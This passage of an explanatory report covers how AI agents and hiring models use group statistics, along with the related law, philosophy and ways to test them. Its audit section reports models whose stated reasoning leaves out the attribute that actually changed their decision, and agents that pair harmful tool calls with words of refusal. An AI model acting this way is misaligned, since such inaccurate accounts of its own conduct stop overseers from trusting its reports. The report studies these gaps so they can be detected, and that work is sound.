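Sometimes the agent has to act before it gets an answer. Suppose it must fill the early booker's slot today, but that patient won't reply until tomorrow. If the agent makes a firm second booking, the expected loss stays at 1.10, whatever the patient replies. If another patient agrees to be on standby, the agent can confirm or cancel tomorrow, and the expected loss falls to 0.38. The standby is worth up to 0.72 units more than the firm booking.

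It helps if the agent says what it has assumed, because otherwise nobody knows that there is anything to correct. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies agents by what they do when they lack a necessary fact: ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and point out their assumptions, or treat a guess as established. Going ahead with a stated assumption can be sensible when the act is easy to undo.

Users often want a chance to check before an agent does something consequential. In 11% of the cases that lost points in the study by Li and colleagues, the user had asked for a draft or a review, or wanted to take the last step personally, and the agent correctly stopped. One agent prepared a job offer without sending it. The simulated user gave the agent five out of five, but the automatic check counted the task as a failure because the offer had not been sent. Training agents on such scores would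 reward them for acting too soon.

In practice, an act can be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake. The clinic finds out the same day, when two patients arrive for one slot, but an employer that rejects a good applicant usually never finds out.

### Outcomes the agent never sees

Suppose an agent hires people from two groups, A and B, and 60% of each group would succeed at the job. The agent doesn't have this figure, so it hires three people from each group. By chance, two of the three from A succeed, but only one of the three from B does. From then on, the agent hires from whichever group has the better record.

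The agent now hires only from group A, so group B's record stays at one success in three while group A's settles near 60%. With about 96% probability, group A's record never falls below group B's and the agent never corrects its mistake. Group B's bad start was not especially unlikely, since a group with a 60% success rate has a 35% chance of producing at most one success in three hires.

If group B had instead started with three successes out of three, the agent would have hired more people from it and soon discovered that its rate was closer to 60%. Further hiring tends to correct beliefs that are too favorable, but a belief that is too unfavorable can last forever if the agent stops hiring from the group. The employer may also have no reason to investigate, because when both groups are equally good, hiring only from group A produces just as many successes and the whole loss falls on group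 B.

The agent could fix this by giving one job in ten to someone from the group with the worse record. Of the next 300 hires, 30 would come from group B and about 18 of those would succeed, bringing the group's record to about 19 in 33, or 58%. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means relying on what has worked so far. Exploration does no harm in this example, but a lender that explores may lose money, and a hospital may give patients a worse treatment.

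### Biases that models form for themselves

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) proposed that human stereotypes can arise from too little exploration. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for the same effect. Each model played a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents came from four villages. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a job opening and one applicant from each village, chose one, learned whether that person was a good fit, and earned a point if so. In the main version, every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, so the villages did not differ.

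The researchers used an index to measure how much each village ended up with its own kind of job, such as law and banking or cleaning and dishwashing. Random choices would score 0.25. Human players scored 0.84 and the leading models scored 1.39 on average. Newer and larger models tended to separate the villages more than older ones, even though they do better on standard bias tests that use only one question at a time.

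The high success rate helps explain this. If the first village a model chooses for a banking job succeeds, as it usually does, the model has little reason to try another village for the next banking job. When the researchers lowered the success rate to 10%, GPT-4o assigned jobs almost at random, presumably because no village's early record looked good. With more realistic rates, which varied from 6% to 87% by job, GPT-4o's index rose again to between 0.60 and 0.82.

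Always choosing the same village earned the models as many points as any other strategy, but it harmed villagers by shutting them out of jobs they could have done. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had much less effect than changing what earned points. The researchers added a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of people from that village whom the model had already hired for that type of job. The first such hire earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, and the tenth earned a tenth of a point. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini separated the villages less than random choice would have.

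In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education also lowered the index, by 0.70 on average, while adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. When groups really do differ in their success rates, for example because of education, the model gives up some successes to earn the diversity bonus. A clinic or employer that doesn't yet know whether groups differ has a good reason to accept some lost successes in order to explore first.

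Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, looked for a similar effect in a simulated workplace. The workers were identical agents known only by number. They received tasks at random and succeeded 80% of the time, whatever the task. They talked to one another, then judged who suited which jobs. In some runs, another agent then became the boss and assigned tasks based on everything that had happened so far.

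The study's index of role stereotyping averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 with a boss. The index multiplies the largest category's share by the logarithm of the number of categories. With four types of job, an even spread would score 0.35. A score of 0.7 means about half of the associations fell into one type, and 0.9 means about 65% did.

This is weaker evidence than the hiring game. A worker who happens to get several management tasks will look like a manager, so some unevenness is inevitable, and the study doesn't report how much would arise by chance. A language model also judged that stereotypes were present in 98% to 100% of runs, with or without a boss, so its judgments can't distinguish the two conditions. And because the workers belonged to no groups, the reputations they acquired were individual. The increase under a boss is still informative. A boss who assigns tasks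 by reputation gives each worker more of the same experience, which then seems to confirm the reputation.

### When everyone uses the same model

People who get a bad decision in one place can often try elsewhere, but this helps less when the decision-makers share a model. Suppose five employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, all five employers reject only about 3 in 10,000 qualified applicants. If the employers share one model, they all reject the same 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who looked at one employer at a time would see no difference.

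Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and on average it recommended against 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with the roughly 3% expected if four independent models each rejected 42%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were not recommended for any. Both rates were also higher than a baseline calculated from each position's actual rejection rate.

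In a simulation, even the least successful applicant passed with 52 of the 495 models. But applicants would need to apply for 25 related positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Part of this may be because some people really are less suited to most of the jobs, so even perfect models would often reject the same people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, so employers had less reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the concentration at pymetrics came from shared errors.

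In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) could separate some of the errors from sound judgments. They had ten language models from different companies choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and changed only one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. If each model independently rejected half of the applicants, about 1% would be excluded.

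It happened to 5.6% with base models and 17.3% with versions given further training. Most of the increase seems to come from those versions agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with the same qualifications. The models were fairly small, open ones that saw only short profiles, so the figures may not carry over to the leading systems. Still, the results suggest that buying from different suppliers offers only partial protection.

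*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that far more applicants were excluded by every firm when all the firms used the same model than when they used different ones, even if those were made by the same company.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the important question is who ends up with a job, not how many rejections each person gets. If employers fill the same number of jobs either way, a shared model changes who is left out, but not necessarily how many. This is a fair objection to counting rejections alone, but a shared model also affects what employers can learn. When employers use different models, one employer may hire people another wrongly rejected, and those people's success is evidence of the mistake. When all employers reject the same people, none has a record of how those people would have done.

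## Ethical and legal limits on using group statistics

Suppose the model that several employers share is accurate and rejects an applicant because most people with a similar background fail at the job. The applicant may still object to being judged by how other people performed. Philosophers have studied this complaint mostly through court cases, because courts often refuse to act on a statistic even when it makes a claim very probable.

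### A high probability without a verdict

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizer, who has no tickets or witnesses, sues one spectator chosen at random. In civil cases, the claimant normally wins if the claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator didn't pay. By this reasoning, the organizer could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. A court that cared only about the number of mistakes would accept this, since ruling against everyone makes 499 mistakes and ruling for everyone makes 501. Most people think such verdicts would be wrong.

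People are reluctant to assign liability on group statistics alone, even when the percentage is high. In another standard case, a bus forces a car off the road at night, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses there. In a second version, half the buses are blue, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 80% in both versions. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells found that people judged the probability to be about the same in cases like these, but were much less willing to hold the company liable on the traffic figures alone.

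Practical worries explain some of this reluctance. A driver who offers only traffic figures as evidence may be hiding something better, and the company would have to pay for every unexplained accident, including the 20% that other companies' buses cause. But many people still object even when the example rules out these worries.

### What the statistic may lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal link to the fact in question. If the bus was blue, its color helped cause the witness's report. The company's share of the traffic had no such link to the accident. A common cause can also provide the link. Dana's habits helped produce the twelve results in the attendance record and will also affect attendance at the next appointment. Other young patients' absences have no such link to Dana.

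Critics such as Frederick Schauer reply that all evidence is in some sense statistical, since we trust the witness only because witnesses like this one are usually right. Thomson could answer that the witness's report still has a causal link to the bus, but she would then have to explain why the link matters. Verdicts based on such witnesses would be wrong about 20 times in 100, as often as verdicts based on the traffic figures.

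David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the difference between a witness's testimony and statistics is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had not been blue, the witness probably wouldn't have said that it was, but the traffic figures would have been the same. They defend the legal distinction by pointing to incentives, because they don't think courts should accept more mistakes just to have sensitive beliefs. If the rodeo's organizer can win against any spectator on statistics alone, one who pays is as likely to lose in court as one who doesn't, so the threat of a lawsuit gives nobody a reason to pay.

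The same is true at the clinic. If the agent uses only the rate among 400 young patients, Dana's estimate is just 0.25 percentage points higher after a missed appointment than after a kept one. If it combines the group rate with Dana's record, as in the earlier calculation, Dana's 18% falls to 17% after a kept appointment and rises to 22% after a missed one.

But sensitivity seems too strict as a general requirement. Ernest Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of trash down a chute and believes it has reached the basement. The person would believe this even if the bag had got stuck, yet the belief seems reasonable. American courts likewise presume that a properly mailed letter arrived, although the sender would have the same evidence if it had been lost. The incentive argument also has little force when people can't control the outcome, as with most diseases.

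Other philosophers focus on the harm of being wrong about someone. Moral encroachment is the view that we need more evidence before we may believe something when the moral stakes are higher. Rima Basu discusses a waiter who uses accurate statistics to predict that a Black customer will leave a small tip. She argues that this belief can itself wrong the customer, even if the waiter is polite and the prediction comes true. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger is more concerned with accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. When many people accept the same generalization about a group, the same individuals suffer from the mistakes repeatedly, as Black club members would if visitors regularly took them for attendants.

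But high stakes raise the standard for every kind of evidence. If an 80% probability isn't enough to blame the bus company, the witness's report shouldn't be enough either, so moral encroachment doesn't explain why people accept the report but not the statistic. Some critics also hold that belief should depend only on the evidence. Georgi Gardiner argues that people with racist beliefs have usually handled their evidence badly, and that this is enough to explain what is wrong with those beliefs.

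An agent can take account of moral stakes without settling this dispute, because it can act on a probability without believing anything further. The clinic can count the harm of a wrong judgment among the losses it uses to set its decision threshold. An agent can also easily apply Bolinger's distinction by writing "45% risk" in Dana's file, which leaves the matter open, instead of "will miss appointment", which treats it as settled for whoever reads the file next.

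None of these explanations fits every case. The incentive argument is the most convincing for an agent that judges people's conduct, because it gives a reason to prefer personal evidence even when a group statistic is equally accurate.

### Treating someone as an individual

In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) quotes an experiment participant on the case of a man whom a lender had rejected because of earlier borrowers' records. The participant thought it unfair to decide "by just comparing him to other people", because "He isn't the same person". Taken literally, this objection would also rule out learning from experience, as Bradford Hill pointed out about doctors. Philosophers have therefore looked for a requirement that people can meet.

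Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about groups. An agent passes this test if it combines Dana's attendance record with the group rate, but fails if it double-books Dana's slot because of the booking date without opening the record. But the test also allows a lender to use race or sex if it helps predict repayment, and a lender who leaves it out does worse on the test. Anyone who thinks lenders should ignore race needs a further reason, such as the history of discrimination or the repeated harm to the same people.

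Under Benjamin Eidelson's account, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how someone has used their freedom to shape their life, and must not belittle their ability to choose differently. Dana's record is this kind of evidence, unlike Dana's age. An agent may still consider the rate among young patients, but it shouldn't assume that a young patient can't be reliable. Eidelson's account captures what people often resent about stereotypes, but a record can also mislead. If Dana missed the one appointment because a bus broke down, the absence isn't evidence of Dana's choices.

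A developer may answer the participant's complaint by collecting more data to help the model recognize more exceptions. Binns gives two reasons why this may fail. The necessary data may not exist, as with rejected loan applicants. Accurate data may also record an injustice. If managers give women unfairly poor reviews, a model can predict those reviews correctly and still harm women who apply for promotion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Austria's employment service used to score job seekers' prospects. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programs. Even if those groups did find work less often, this could have been a reason to give them more support.

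### Insurance and the *Manhart* case

Insurers often defend group statistics by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer should pay in proportion to their expected cost. Suppose the clinic charged patients for the expected loss from an empty slot, which is 3 units multiplied by the chance of a missed appointment. If it looked only at age, patients under 30 would pay 0.9 units, even if they had never missed an appointment, and older patients, who miss 20% of their appointments, would pay 0.6. If the clinic also used Dana's record, Dana would pay 0.54. Actuarial fairness doesn't determine which fee is right, because the expected cost depends on the group a person is compared with.

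The clinic could also charge everyone 0.72 units, based on the overall rate of 24%. Low-risk patients would then subsidize high-risk ones, but fairness sometimes requires treating people alike despite different risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner even though some passengers are much less likely to carry something forbidden.

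The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power took almost 15% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled that the practice was illegal sex discrimination. It reasoned that the law protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man. Those women paid more during their working lives and got nothing extra in return.

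The department argued that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The court replied that people at low risk always subsidize people at high risk in group insurance, and that nobody considers it unfair when healthy employees pay as much as unhealthy ones. This reply is persuasive because the department had chosen to divide its employees by sex when it could have used other predictors of a long life or none at all.

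*Manhart* concerned employers and didn't stop ordinary insurers from using sex to set prices. The EU's highest court went further in 2011, banning sex-based premiums in new insurance contracts from December 2012. Such bans tend to raise young women's car insurance premiums, because young women have fewer accidents than young men. Baumann likewise finds cases where constraints meant to make decisions fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

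### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge cited his high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualized sentence, and that he could not challenge it because the company kept its method secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. It accepted that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. A judge may therefore consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also warn judges about the tool's limits. Compliance is hard to check because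 a judge who has seen a high score can give other reasons for a long sentence without knowing how much the score influenced the decision.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took sex into account. The court allowed this because men and women reoffend at different rates, so including sex makes the scores more accurate. Accuracy had been no defense in *Manhart*, but that case was decided under employment discrimination law, while Loomis's claim was about fair procedure. The same kind of statistic can therefore be illegal in a pension plan and acceptable at sentencing.

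COMPAS doesn't use race, but its errors differ by race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall rates differ, as in this invented example with 100 people in each group:

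| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high-risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Scored low-risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Scored high-risk among those who do not reoffend | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

A score has the same meaning in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high score in group 1. Computer scientists have proved that, when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can both give scores the same meaning in each group and have equal error rates. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone suggest the more practical test of whether developers could make a model more accurate for a disadvantaged group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others.

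### Credit scores and the right to reasons

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit information company. SCHUFA calculates scores on the assumption that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics. It told the woman her score but would not disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

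Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the lender could not explain them because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated them.

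Such scoring is therefore illegal unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include letting the person ask a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under the ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having its agent produce only a score that somebody else nearly always follows. Double-booking Dana's slot probably doesn't affect Dana significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing Dana treatment could.

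German law also limits which statistics a score may use. A scientifically recognized method must show that the data are relevant, and a score can't rest on a person's address alone. A lender therefore can't reject someone only because their neighbors don't repay, though the address can still be one factor among several.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that rejects an application must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender says that the applicant's income was too small for the loan, the applicant can correct a wrong figure or ask for a smaller loan. But a specific reason can still rest on a group statistic, because income counts only because of how earlier borrowers repaid. Regulation B also forbids scoring systems from using race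 or sex, however well they predict repayment. A statistically sound system may use age, but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over.

### Rules on automated decisions in late 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission has recently joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). A rule has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but excludes one group much more often than others without sufficient justification. This matters for AI agents because a model can produce a disparate impact without any instruction to consider race or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also eliminated or narrowed three of Regulation B's protections. Two organizations sued over this on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*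 (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

Some states are adding their own rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 and the state replaced it in May. Scace (2026) writes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the new act focuses on notice. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

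Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. It exempts "routine scheduling" that doesn't materially affect access to a service, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that double-books Dana's slot. If an agent refused to give Dana appointments, the act would apply, and the clinic would have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. Dana could ask the clinic to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person reconsider the case without simply following the system. The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so Dana could correct a file that wrongly listed eleven missed appointments but couldn't use this right to dispute the 45% rate for early bookings.

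Colorado published interim draft rules on automated decision-making in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve more months to comply, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The state has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

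California's rules take effect on the same day. They apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement, while Colorado's also cover systems that guide or assist a person (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But where California's rules apply, they generally require more of businesses. A business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions, including for some hiring systems.

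The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EU member states have also agreed on their position on changes to the GDPR and will now negotiate with the other EU institutions, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until those talks produce a new law, Article 22 of the GDPR applies as it stands.

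### Whether an agent can ignore a trait

When the law forbids using someone's race or sex, an operator might tell the agent to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works. They wrote 65 scenarios in which a model had to make a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. They compared the model's answers to the full and blinded versions.

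They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between the answers to the full and blinded versions. If a model ignored race and gender, the distance would be zero.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
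| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really didn't know. The first three instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people. With the redacted copy, the differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. A model can therefore treat groups more equally on average while making different decisions about individuals than it would if blinded. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men of every race by default, but favored women when asked to answer as if it didn't know.

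These distances don't show how many decisions changed. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 99.99% to 99.5%, the distance is 3.9, about the same as GPT-4.1's average without instructions, but the answer is still yes. Both models are also old as of late 2026. Still, the experiment shows that an operator can't assume that telling a model to ignore a trait has the same effect as removing the trait.

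Christian and Mazor then let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself, which saw nothing else. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen2.5-7B used this option 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used it. GPT-4.1's messages never stated race or gender after it was told to ignore them, but 33% revealed gender through pronouns such as "he" or "she".

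To test how the models would use a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted questions themselves and gave the models the copy's replies. Both models mostly followed these replies. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favored any group. A similar test with 60 disputes between a user and someone else was less successful. The models followed the blinded copy in 79% to 85% of cases, more often when it sided with the user. An operator who wants a blind decision should therefore use the copy's answer directly and not let the original model overrule it.

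The simplest solution is to remove the trait before the agent sees the file. If a clinic doesn't want its agent to consider age, it can delete Dana's date of birth from the file, though it should keep the date elsewhere to check whether the agent's errors differ by age. But the agent may still infer the trait from what remains, as the models did when they guessed users' identities from their hobbies. For example, a note that Dana needs an appointment outside school hours could reveal Dana's approximate age.

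## What good behavior looks like and how to test for it

Operators can't rely on instructions to control how an agent uses group statistics, because telling a model to ignore a trait can move its answers further from the ones it gives when the trait is hidden. They can test the agent's behavior instead, but they first have to specify exactly what it should do.

### A specification that can be checked

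A good agent uses a relevant and permitted base rate when it has no better evidence about a person, and relies on that rate less as such evidence grows. It sets the rate aside when it learns a decisive fact, ignores irrelevant details, and asks a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. It can also name the group whose rate it used.

The table has a test of the clinic's agent for each of these. As before, early bookers miss 45% of their appointments, later bookers miss 19%, and all patients miss 24% on average. The threshold for double-booking is 40%.

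| Behavior | Input | What to measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate | A new patient who booked early, and another who booked later | Whether the agent double-books each slot | It double-books only the early booker's slot |
| Shifts to personal evidence | Both patients with identical records of 2, 12 and 90 past appointments | The gap between its two risk estimates | The gap shrinks from 26 points to about 22, 12 and 3 |
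| Changes course on a decisive fact | A note that the patient went into hospital this morning, or did so last year | Whether the agent gives the slot away | It does so only for this morning's admission |
| Ignores irrelevant detail | The same file with and without a note that the patient is left-handed | How often the decision changes | No more often than between two runs on an identical file |
| Asks when it is worthwhile | An early booker with no record, and a message that costs 0.2 or 0.9 units | Whether the agent sends the message | It sends the message at 0.2 units but not at 0.9 |
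| Names the group | A question about which group's rate it used, then the same file without that group | The answer, and whether the estimate changes | Removing the named group changes the estimate, and removing others doesn't |

The calculation of the shrinking gap gives the group's rate the same weight as 10 past appointments, as in the earlier calculation for Dana. The message test uses the earlier result that a reply from such a patient is worth 0.72 units. If the clinic or the law forbids using a trait, such as race, the agent passes only if that trait makes no difference at all.

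The note about last year's admission tests whether an agent wrongly treats every mention of a hospital as an exception. MedEinst doesn't count this error.

### One case in twelve versions

An operator can combine several of these tests by writing twelve versions of one patient's file, one for each pairing of three group labels with four kinds of personal fact. Label A means the patient booked early, label B means the patient booked later, and the third label gives no booking date. The table shows the right estimate and action for each version.

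| Personal fact | Label A | Label B | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45%, double-book | 19%, leave alone | 24%, leave alone |
| Irrelevant: left-handed | 45%, double-book | 19%, leave alone | 24%, leave alone |
| Moderate: missed 1 of 12 appointments | 25%, leave alone | 13%, leave alone | 15%, leave alone |
| Decisive: went into hospital this morning | Near 100%, give the slot away | Near 100%, give the slot away | Near 100%, give the slot away |

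The gap between labels A and B should be 26 points without a personal fact or with the irrelevant one, 12 with the attendance record and about zero with the hospital note. An agent that ignores groups has no gap in any row. One that reduces people to their group still has a gap of 26 points after it reads the attendance record. One that exaggerates group differences starts with a gap above 26 points, much as four models did in the experiment with demographic profiles. The version without a label helps locate the error. If the agent estimates 24% both for label B and for no label, it is ignoring the lower risk of later bookers.

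Testing a version of the case that adds an irrelevant fact, such as that the person is left-handed, distinguishes bias from general instability. Without that version, an operator could mistake an agent that reacts to any change for one that reacts specifically to group membership. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that search for and rank résumés could react about as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender.

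The good attendance record is a reason not to double-book the slot, so an agent that never double-books anyone with a record would pass that row. The operator should therefore add a patient who missed 8 of 12 appointments. The correct estimates are then 57%, 45% and 47%, and the agent should double-book all three slots.

The agent should read each version in a separate session, so that it can't compare them, and should read each one several times. The operator should record what the agent did to the calendar, which files it opened, whether it asked anything and what probability it stated. The operator should ask for the probability in another separate session, because stating a number first might change the decision.

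### Comparing words with acts

An operator who records only stated probabilities assumes that they reflect the information behind the agent's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this assumption on medical diagnoses. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision. If the stated probability includes all the relevant information the model used, the decision shouldn't help predict who has the condition among patients given the same probability.

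Suppose the clinic's agent estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of missing their appointments, but double-books only half of their slots. If the patients in that half miss more appointments than the others, the agent used information that it left out of its estimate. Yamin and colleagues found omissions of this kind, but they were small in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also found that capable models are fairly consistent. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models and much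 less well for weaker ones.

A strong agent's stated probabilities are therefore worth recording, but the agent may still act at the wrong threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a test in which models could decline to answer and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0 to 100. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but most of them kept answering when the penalty was high enough to make declining the better choice. The clinic can run a similar test by checking whether its agent leaves Dana's ordinary slot alone but double-books the scanner, where an empty slot costs more.

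What a model says about a social group can also differ from the choices it makes for members of that group. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) told models about a choice someone had made, such as whether to evacuate before a flood, and asked which group that person probably belonged to. GPT-4o's answers showed a significant bias in 1 of 12 cases. When GPT-4o instead invented characters from each group and decided what they would do, its decisions differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12 cases. For example, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed advice not to join a protest, while no Black character did.

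Part of this contrast may come from the method. The direct question allowed the answer "unknown", but each character had to choose. GPT-4o also took the coming decision into account when it wrote most of the characters. In the flood scenario, the differences by race and gender disappeared when it wrote the characters without considering the decision. In all six comparisons with research on real people, the differences went in the same direction, but the researchers couldn't compare their sizes, so their conclusion that the model amplifies these differences is less secure.

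An agent's explanation may also omit the group membership that changed its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed one attribute at a time in applications for jobs, loans and university places, and gave both versions to seven models. When the decision changed, they checked whether the model's written reasoning cited the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. All the uncited gender effects favored women, and all the uncited effects of race or ethnicity favored minorities.

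A model may mention a group without using it in its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely background and dismissed it as irrelevant. To test whether an agent can name the group it relied on, an operator therefore has to change the group and see whether the decision changes. The operator should also check that the test works, for example by planting biases in a model and seeing how many the test finds. Arcuschin and colleagues did this, and their method found 85% of the hidden biases they had planted.

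Other audits compare words and acts on different subjects:

- *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time.
- *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares models' stated values with the actions they choose, and finds that several models matched the two less well in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones.
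- In *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.57% of the 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call combined a harmful act with words of refusal or objection. An auditor who read only the text could have mistaken these for safe outcomes.
- *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) studies a manager agent that reviews a trader and sets the trader's capital in the same response. It counts praise with a cut, or criticism with a rise, as a contradiction.

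A clinic could use the last method to compare the note an agent writes in a patient's file with what the agent does with that patient's appointment slot.

### How many cases a test needs

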